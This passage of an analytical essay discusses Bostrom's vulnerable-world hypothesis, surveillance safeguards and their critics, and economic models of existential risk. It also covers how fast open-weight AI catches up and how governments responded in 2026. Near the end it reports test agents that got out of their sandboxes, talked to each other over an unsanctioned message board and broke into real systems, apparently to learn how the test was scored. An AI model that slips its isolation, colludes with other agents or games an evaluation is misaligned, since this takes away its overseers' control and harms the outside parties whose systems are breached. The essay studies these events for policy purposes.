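Suppose five organizations each hold a digital key, and any three can switch the system on. If each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of would-be tyrants, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is under 1 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance of responding in a real emergency, at least three will almost certainly respond. Both results rely on independence, which is a weak assumption. A government that had taken over one keyholder could probably pressure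 the others, and a false alarm might convince all five at once.

Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Such surveillance would suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He wants mathematical proofs of this where they are possible, for instance about encryption, and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

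Nielsen is hopeful partly because existing systems are so poorly designed for this purpose. Most have had little outside oversight, and few divide the work among organizations with different motives or face real competition. He also finds it surprising that companies such as Apple have done relatively little harm to individuals with the data they hold. But those companies mostly operate under courts, elections and a free press, which an established tyranny would weaken. Nielsen has described a research goal rather than a working design. He remains extremely hesitant about the High-tech Panopticon and suspects there are other ways out.

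A system that governments leave unused would also be hard to make reliable. Nuclear power stations and airlines became safer partly because their operators learned from thousands of minor failures. Officials could run exercises on a standby system, but real attackers would behave less predictably than people pretending to be attackers. Using the system more often would provide better evidence of how well it works, but would reduce the privacy that standby mode was supposed to protect.

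### Could the surveillance be worse than the danger?

Some critics think that preparing in this way could itself cause a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this "response risk" in *Democratising Risk*. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority and escape public scrutiny, and give the fall of the Weimar Republic as one example. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where the executive used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

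Cremer and Kemp use nuclear weapons as their example of a response to an existential threat. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear strike and to keep far more military information secret. In their view, these changes made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer. The president's authority is the extreme case of a rapid standby system, and its drawback is that a decision made in minutes leaves no time for anyone else to object.

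Cremer and Kemp also say that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. In 2014, an official privacy board reviewed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case involving a threat to the country in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Governments can therefore run surveillance programs for years without good evidence that they work. A High-tech Panopticon might still work, because continuous video contains much more information than phone records.

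Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the government's surveillance. So at least some democracies can reverse surveillance powers. But this reversal depended on a leak and a free press, and a system that watched everyone would make leaks much harder.

Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call near-total surveillance and policing his "preferred solution", since he explicitly gives no overall verdict. Their warning that an aspiring autocrat could use his recommendations is more defensible. They propose letting ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks to accept and which powers to allow. Citizens could not do this in an emergency that lasted a few days, so even this democratic alternative has to start early.

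In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating distant risks as immediate threats. A threat, such as an approaching army, is direct and may justify exceptional measures for as long as it lasts. A risk is a set of conditions that might someday lead to harm. If governments treat every such condition as an emergency, the emergency may never end. A standby system against unknown inventions has this problem, because nobody could ever announce that the last black ball had been found.

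They also ask who would speak for humanity, and warn that a global security policy could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Bostrom's paper gives them some reason to worry. He says that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in a sufficiently dire emergency. He claims only that such dominance would be enough to prevent devastation, not that it would be just. People in other countries could still reasonably see it as a threat.

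Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would increase the danger even if humanity's survival were the only goal. The state would have to stay in power to prevent catastrophe, so it would have reason to crush dissent and block inventions that might strengthen its rivals, even protective ones. It would also want powerful weapons and might look for black balls that others were forbidden to seek. A small ruling group could then harm most of humanity and still benefit.

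History supports part of this, because governments have killed tens of millions of their own citizens through massacres and famines. The argument is strongest against a single world state, since no rival could restrain it or shelter its opponents. It applies less to a group of democracies that each built a limited system and let the others inspect it. When a reader suggested that strong surveillance could be temporary, Tabarrok replied that this would require a reliable way to take the powers back, which nobody has provided.

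A rough calculation shows that even a small risk of tyranny could cancel the benefit of a standby system. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a Type-1 vulnerability appears, and that the system would then cut the chance of devastation from 90 to 40 per cent. It would prevent a 0.05 per cent chance of devastation each year. If it created more than a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of an equally bad tyranny, the world would be better off without it. Nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny to within one in 2,000, so the case for building the system now is weak unless vulnerabilities are considerably more likely than assumed here. If the yearly chance of a vulnerability were 5 per cent, the case would be much stronger.

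### Preparing the slow steps first

Governments can also prepare in ways that are useful sooner and harder to abuse. Bostrom says it might be prudent to start with the areas where black balls seem most likely to appear. In biotechnology, he suggests tracking important materials and equipment, checking customers and laboratory staff, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. He also wants funders to consider whether a discovery would reduce the skill a terrorist needs.

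Such measures lower the hazard before full control is ready. Suppose full control takes 24 years, but partial measures halve the hazard after two. If the hazard starts at 0.01 a year, they raise the chance of surviving the 24 years from 79 to 88 per cent. If it starts at 0.5, the chance is only about 0.15 per cent even with them. Partial measures are therefore valuable against moderate dangers but would not replace a fast response to an extreme one.

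Governments could shorten the response by doing some of the slow work early. They could draft laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties that would take effect only after an agreed trigger. Existing drafts helped Congress respond faster after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. This preparation would not require anyone to wear a surveillance camera before the danger appears. Suppose that explaining and negotiating an agreement takes ten years and building its institutions takes another five. With a hazard of 0.05 per year, the chance of surviving all 15 years is 47 per cent. If governments have finished negotiating before the danger appears, the chance rises to 78 per cent.

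Governments negotiating a treaty in advance would not know exactly what they were agreeing to control. They could be more specific about pathogens than about inventions that nobody has imagined. A trigger would also need a trusted body to decide when the danger was real, and a country that expected to gain from the technology might dispute its decision.

Some protections work even if nobody identifies the attacker. Bostrom recommends promoting disease monitoring, public health services and better air filters. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent just over two thirds of those infections will make an outbreak shrink, whoever started it. Such measures are close to the technological adaptation that Tabarrok favors, and they create much less danger of tyranny than watching everyone.

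But controls on laboratories would not have prevented easy nukes, and air filters would not stop a nuclear first strike. Bostrom also says that the protection targeted measures provide might be temporary, and he still thinks fundamental changes in policing and global governance are possibly the only general solution. Someone who prefers targeted measures has to accept that they would fail against a few possible inventions, and judge that this risk is smaller than the risk of building the general solution.

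## What do models predict when safety responds to danger?

Several economists have modelled a society that spends more on safety as danger grows. In the best-known model, civilization has a good chance of surviving indefinitely, even though each new technology by itself makes the world more dangerous. Bostrom's critics hope for this outcome, but it depends on how much people value safety and who decides how much to spend on it.

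### Why richer people buy more safety

The central idea comes from *Life and Growth* (2016) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them, but another year of life matters more because they have more to enjoy in it.

Jones's 2013 draft of the article starts with a "Russian roulette" model, in which each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually makes people richer but has a small chance of killing them. Their satisfaction from consuming an amount c is

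u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where death counts as zero and ū is a constant that makes life worth living. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 2, doubling people's consumption makes another dollar worth a quarter as much to them. If γ is above 1, satisfaction can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

Suppose γ is 2, ū is 1, and consumption, c, is measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. A year of life is then worth c − 1 years' consumption, which is 4 years' for someone at level 5 and 20 years' for someone at level 21. If research raises consumption by 2 per cent but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, people should continue it only until they reach about level 21.

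In Jones's richer model, research can also save lives, so society doesn't have to stop it. Scientists and workers move from consumer goods into safety, provided the value of life rises faster than the death rate falls. Jones's figures suggest that any γ above about 1.3 would be enough. Long-run consumption growth would then average roughly 56 per cent of the rate it could otherwise reach across his estimates.

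There is some evidence of such a shift. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007. Jones cites two studies that found the value people put on life rose about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of around 2. But he also cites a review that found this value rose more slowly than income, which would suggest a γ below 1. Health spending is also a poor guide to spending against global catastrophe, because patients buy treatment for themselves, whereas a country that prevents a pandemic mostly protects foreigners.

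Jones (2023) applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma*. According to the essay *AI acceleration*, he finds that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. In the roulette model, for example, people at level 5 already have 80 per cent of the greatest possible satisfaction, so they should accept at most a 20 per cent risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth, but up to 50 per cent for a second lifetime at their present income. People may therefore become more careful in general as they get richer and still gamble on a dangerous technology that promises longer lives.

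### A hazard that rises and then falls

Growth does no harm in Jones's richer model. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out, it is only worth less than safety. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made growth itself dangerous and asked whether civilization would survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) then rebuilt the model in a paper with the same title. They study existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, which is much worse than Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Their hazard function is

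δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

- δ is the hazard, the yearly rate at which catastrophe strikes.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger.
- A is the level of technology, which equals the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety.
- x is the share of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest by paying for protection or by forgoing risky products.
- α is the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology advances by 1 per cent and x stays the same.
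- β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when people cut x by 1 per cent.

A planner chooses x every year to maximize people's expected satisfaction, giving the distant future less weight than the present. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and have less to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough that some safety is worth the lost consumption, the planner starts to reduce x. From then on, x falls fast enough to outweigh technology's growing danger, so the hazard declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

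The chance of surviving forever is exp(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future years. This chance is above zero only if the hazard falls toward zero fast enough to keep X finite. When β is greater than α, the hazard falls fast enough if γ is greater than 1. If γ is 1 or less, it falls too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is certain. Catastrophe is also certain when β is no greater than α, because the hazard would not fall even if people put all their economic growth into safety, and they could lower it only by letting consumption shrink toward zero.

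In their main example, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Year 0 is 1949, and year 75 is roughly the present. The hazard is about 0.11 per cent in year 75 and rises to about 0.18 per cent around year 100, when the planner begins to restrict consumption. In the long run, x falls by 1.2 per cent a year, consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent, and the hazard falls by 0.4 per cent, halving about every 170 years. Counting from year 75, even this perfectly governed world has only about a 65 per cent chance of surviving forever.

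The 65 per cent figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Aschenbrenner's 2019 version also puts the present hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year, but its different assumptions about production and safety give a survival chance of only 19.3 per cent. He also found it "surprisingly possible" that danger grows with the economy faster than research can reduce it, which would make catastrophe inevitable. Observation will not settle the matter soon, because in his simulation an observer looking at a few hundred years around the present would probably see only rising risk.

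### Between frozen policy and perfect policy

A planner who responds perfectly and at once is the opposite extreme from the fixed governance that Bostrom's critics complain about. If x stayed at 1 in the example above, the chance of survival would be 71 per cent over the next century but only 6 per cent over two centuries. With the planner, the chance of survival would be above 65 per cent over any period, however long.

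Aschenbrenner makes a similar comparison. If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, and the danger grows with the size of the economy, the hazard rises without limit. If the share can change, the hazard can eventually fall to zero. These results give the adaptation objection its clearest support, since they show that whether the same technology is fatal can depend on policy.

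Real governments respond late, but neither version of the model includes a delay. To add one, suppose the world always adopts the planner's choice of x after a delay of L years. The hazard in any year is then what the planner would have faced L years earlier, multiplied by exp(αgL), where g is the growth rate of technology. The chances below count from year 75.

| Safety policy | Chance of surviving forever |
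|---|---|
| Perfect, no delay | 65% |
| 24 years late | 48% |
| 50 years late | 28% |
| 100 years late | 3% |
| Never changes | 0% |

A 24-year delay, like the American one over DNA orders, would lower civilization's chance of survival by 17 percentage points. It would not make catastrophe certain, because policy would still respond to the danger after a fixed lag, and a planner who expected the delay could do better by starting earlier. But the multiplier also depends on growth, so the same delay does more harm when technology advances faster.

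### One planner for the whole world

The model's assumption of a planner may be a bigger problem than the delay. When the planner lowers x, everyone on Earth gives up the risky products at once, without any cheating or holdout countries. A planner with that power already has the effective policing and global governance that the semi-anarchic default condition lacks. The model is therefore good evidence that rich people would want enough safety to survive, but it does not show how they would get it.

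This matters most for Type-1 dangers. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of David Thorstad's work, the philosopher objected to an early version of the model, arguing that the worst risks plausibly come from technology rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version does tie the hazard to technology, but people still reduce it by consuming less. If anyone could make a deadly pathogen from a published recipe, a richer public willing to give up half its income might still be unable to stop the few people who wanted to use it.

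Separate governments would also choose too little safety. Suppose twenty equal countries each choose their own x and care only about their own citizens. Each bears the full burden of its restraint but receives only a twentieth of the benefit. With the numbers above, once all of them had begun to restrict risk, the hazard would be about eleven times as high as under a single planner who valued the future equally. Getting richer would not remove this gap, because each country would still have an incentive to leave safety to others.

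Governments seem to neglect even cheap safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or lower. That would cut the risk by more than 5 per cent for about 0.06 per cent of world consumption. The 1.85 per cent comes from educated guesses by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the reduction in risk would have to be far smaller than estimated for present policy to resemble the planner's.

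Rivalry between countries could be more dangerous than neglect of safety. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2019 paper, Shulman argued that countries may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Growth would then give rivals more money for weapons as well as for safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models rivalry between companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, and can raise or lower the chance that the result is catastrophic, depending on which side of a cutoff the companies are on. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments help under some conditions. Safety in this model depends on the institutions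 that govern the race, which the single-planner model leaves out.

### Dangers the planner does not see coming

The planner also knows the hazard function in advance, and the hazard changes smoothly as technology advances. A black ball might come without warning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes how society may underestimate existential risk and never act on it if an advanced AI's values are fixed before anyone realizes that consumption raises that risk.

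Suppose that in year 100, just as restrictions begin, a discovery makes the world a hundred times more dangerous at every level of x. If the planner valued the future as highly as before, they would cut consumption overnight to less than a sixth of its former level, and the hazard would rise only about two and a half times. No real government could make such a cut. If policy stayed the same for one year, the chance of catastrophe that year would be 16 per cent.

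Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, the danger from the act of inventing, which they compare to drawing balls from Bostrom's urn. State risk, by contrast, comes from living with technology that already exists. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, as in Jones's roulette model, faster research brings the danger forward without changing the total risk. If running several experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster research raises the total risk unless policy responds strongly enough.

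The urn covers both transition risks and state risks. A Type-0 accident, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet, is a transition risk. Easy nukes would be mostly a state risk, because people could use them in any year after the discovery.

### Does slowing down help?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use state risk to argue for faster growth. A world that stops advancing keeps its present hazard forever, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, and people sooner become rich enough to want safety. In their example, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

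Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since growth makes the world safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on their paper, therefore goes too far when it concludes that danger is something to be "outrun".

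In their own counterexample, safety improves on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology, so the hazard in year t is A × (1+t)^(−2). If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Faster growth is fatal here because institutions improve with time, not in response to danger.

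*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats safety knowledge in a similar way. Knowledge builds up at a steady rate for a given share of research devoted to safety. In its model, unpaced AI development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and an extra year of safety research multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. If researchers could finish that year's work before the danger began, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39 per cent. A pause halfway through would help less, because existing AI systems would remain dangerous during it.

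## Can institutions keep pace when capability jumps?

In the economists' models, safety policy can keep up with danger because danger grows smoothly. Institutions would have much less time to adapt after a capability jump, an advance that quickly achieves what would have taken many years on the earlier trend.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress, then calculated how many years early each advance had arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years' progress in five, so the advance came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if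 it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if it clearly broke from a well-established trend.

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. The size of a jump does not show how dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, while the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures.

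The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average for all technology. Even in this sample, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. But a government has to worry about many capabilities at once. If it watched a hundred, each with the same chance of a jump, it would see about one jump per decade on average.

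AI Impacts found 32 large jumps in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but none in six trends that tracked how well a product served its purpose. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar. A Type-1 vulnerability depends on how cheaply and easily a small group can kill a great many people, which is closer to a measure of purpose. Six trends are too few to rule out a jump in that kind of measure, and easy nukes would have been such a jump.

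A jump in performance can also come with some warning. Physicists who knew about fission could foresee the atomic bomb, although the public did not know that anyone was building one.

AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the present boom in AI, but it had only two years of earlier results to compare. The greater worry with AI is that many technologies could advance very fast together, without any single leap.

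### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably take less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By their estimate, each year the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms make training about three times more efficient, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three.

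More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easiest ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard growth equation:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent. To make technology grow ten times as fast, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 raised to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to stop progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over a decade. The total increase is about 620-fold.

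MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches the total effort of human researchers, far more than required.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because the tenfold correction is a guess and more thinking cannot speed up some experiments, such as studies of ageing in mice. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, but they expect simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as synthetic biology. If they are wrong about simulations, new cyberweapons would arrive much sooner than new pathogens, and governments would have more time to prepare for the pathogens, which are the deadlier danger.

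To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

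Even if technology advanced faster, people would still think, talk and learn at their present speed. If everything sped up equally, history would run faster with the same result. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a world in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables would also lag. In 2020, American regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

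If technology advanced at ten times its historical pace, the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet bomb would shrink to less than five months. The 24-year American delay over DNA orders would allow as much technological change as 240 years do now. If the yearly hazard rose tenfold too, institutions would have to respond ten times faster just to keep the total risk the same.

### Adapting to a capability that has spread

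Some researchers think society can adapt to dangerous AI without stopping its spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They think governments will need to do more of this as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

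Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. If criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can hide employees' contact details (avoidance), train them to recognize such emails (defense) or plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). To keep adapting, society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check the results. They call the capacity to do this "resilience".

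This approach turns co-evolution into a procedure, and most of its measures are modest enough to count as alternatives to Bostrom's remedies. But it depends partly on learning from harm. A country can rerun a manipulated election, but it can't reverse the death of a billion people, so avoidance and defense would be the only options against a black ball. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that AI may create problems faster than society can implement solutions, and note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

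Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains where the time for adaptation might come from. The most advanced models are expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Governments can therefore track the few developers at the frontier, but they can't permanently stop a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, from spreading. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

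She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. During that period governments could strengthen the computer security of power grids, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and monitor disease. They could lengthen the buffer by improving forecasts or delaying the release of dangerous models.

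An adaptation buffer is a form of lead time. Its great advantage over Bostrom's few days of warning is that defenders can study a real model before most attackers have an equivalent. Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. She is pessimistic about a world facing several new threats within a few years, and she doubts the approach would work against AI systems that escape human control.

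### How long is the buffer?

Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, let customers use a model but keep its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of one part of the buffer, the period when a new capability stays under a company's control.

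The research organization Epoch AI collects several of its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared cyber capabilities, meaning skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the results.

| What the testers measured | Published | How far open-weight models lagged |
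|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures depend on how the lag is measured, though every estimate is under a year. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

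A laptop or home computer takes somewhat longer to catch up. Toner wrote that a couple of years often passed before a high-end gaming chip could do what once needed a world-class computing cluster. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay at a year or less for models that fit on consumer hardware.

The full buffer can be longer than these lags, because experts may foresee a capability before any model has it. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. But a lag of six or seven months is much shorter than the response times for explosives, pathogens or DNA orders. It is enough time to repair important software, but probably not to write and enforce a new law.

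### Does slow adoption give governments time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt it widely. A better language model is an invention. It transforms legal work only after someone builds a good research tool with it and most law firms buy that tool and reorganize their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about their paper and book project, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. On catastrophic risks, he concludes that there is work to do but "we're on track".

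In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the inference that institutions will have plenty of time because dangerous uses will spread as slowly as legal software. Their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, so the danger of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how resilient society is.

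Those who remain optimistic about defense find their best evidence in software. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. Governments did not have to ban the tools, although the transition was painful and included teenagers bringing down major websites.

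The same essay criticizes strict controls on AI. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bombs need scarce materials. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so controls would gain only a few months unless governments restricted open-weight models and decided which models companies could release. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer funding better computer security for hospitals and schools, screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

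They say that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government is poor at all of these, which is a problem for this plan. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing. Resilience might well be the best response, but they do not claim that institutions will provide it unprompted.

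### The test of 2026

Governments had begun regulating advanced AI before it caused a serious accident. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California adopted a law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025.

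Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, point out that some of these rules already covered loss of control. California's law requires developers to identify and report such incidents, and the EU's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Including it showed foresight, but Stix and colleagues also found that official definitions disagreed, for example about whether people could regain control afterwards, which could make early warning signs hard to recognize.

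In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

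Other companies had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

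The first new power took effect within weeks of the break-ins, but it was not a response to them, because lawmakers had set the date two years earlier. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission may face a legal challenge, because some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers tests of this kind.

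In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

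Congress had passed none of the main AI bills by December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Governments therefore responded quickly where they could use powers they already had. The Federal Trade Commission used its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, and the European Commission used a law from 2024. This supports preparing the slow steps in advance. Nearly five months without a new American statute is not unusually slow, since Congress took about eight months to pass its law on laboratory pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001. The incidents of 2026 also did far less harm than those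 letters, so a critic can reasonably argue that a worse accident would have produced a stronger response.

#### Capability growth over the same period

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 a year later. At that pace, the leading models would gain about five points between the July break-in and early December, more than half the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

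If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start around July 2028, two years after the break-in. At the same pace, the index would rise another 24 points, the difference between the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025. Nobody knows whether equal gains on this index mean equal increases in danger. Still, officials would probably be regulating systems very different from those that prompted the law.

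The spread of cyber capabilities can be compared more directly with the pace of legislation. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, equivalents would appear between August and November, before any of the federal bills could take effect.

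Epoch AI's October results are consistent with that timetable. In a separate test, it gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers used to have time to distribute a fix after publishing it, but they may now have to deliver it almost immediately.

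American oversight also had a gap for open-weight models, where the buffer was running out. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly did not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Companies usually know about serious risks long before governments can respond, but they have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

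On the evidence up to early December, a dangerous cyber capability spreads beyond a few companies before the United States can respond with a new law. These comparisons do not show that institutions failed, because the agents that escaped caused limited damage and several investigations had only begun.

### Can AI speed up governance?

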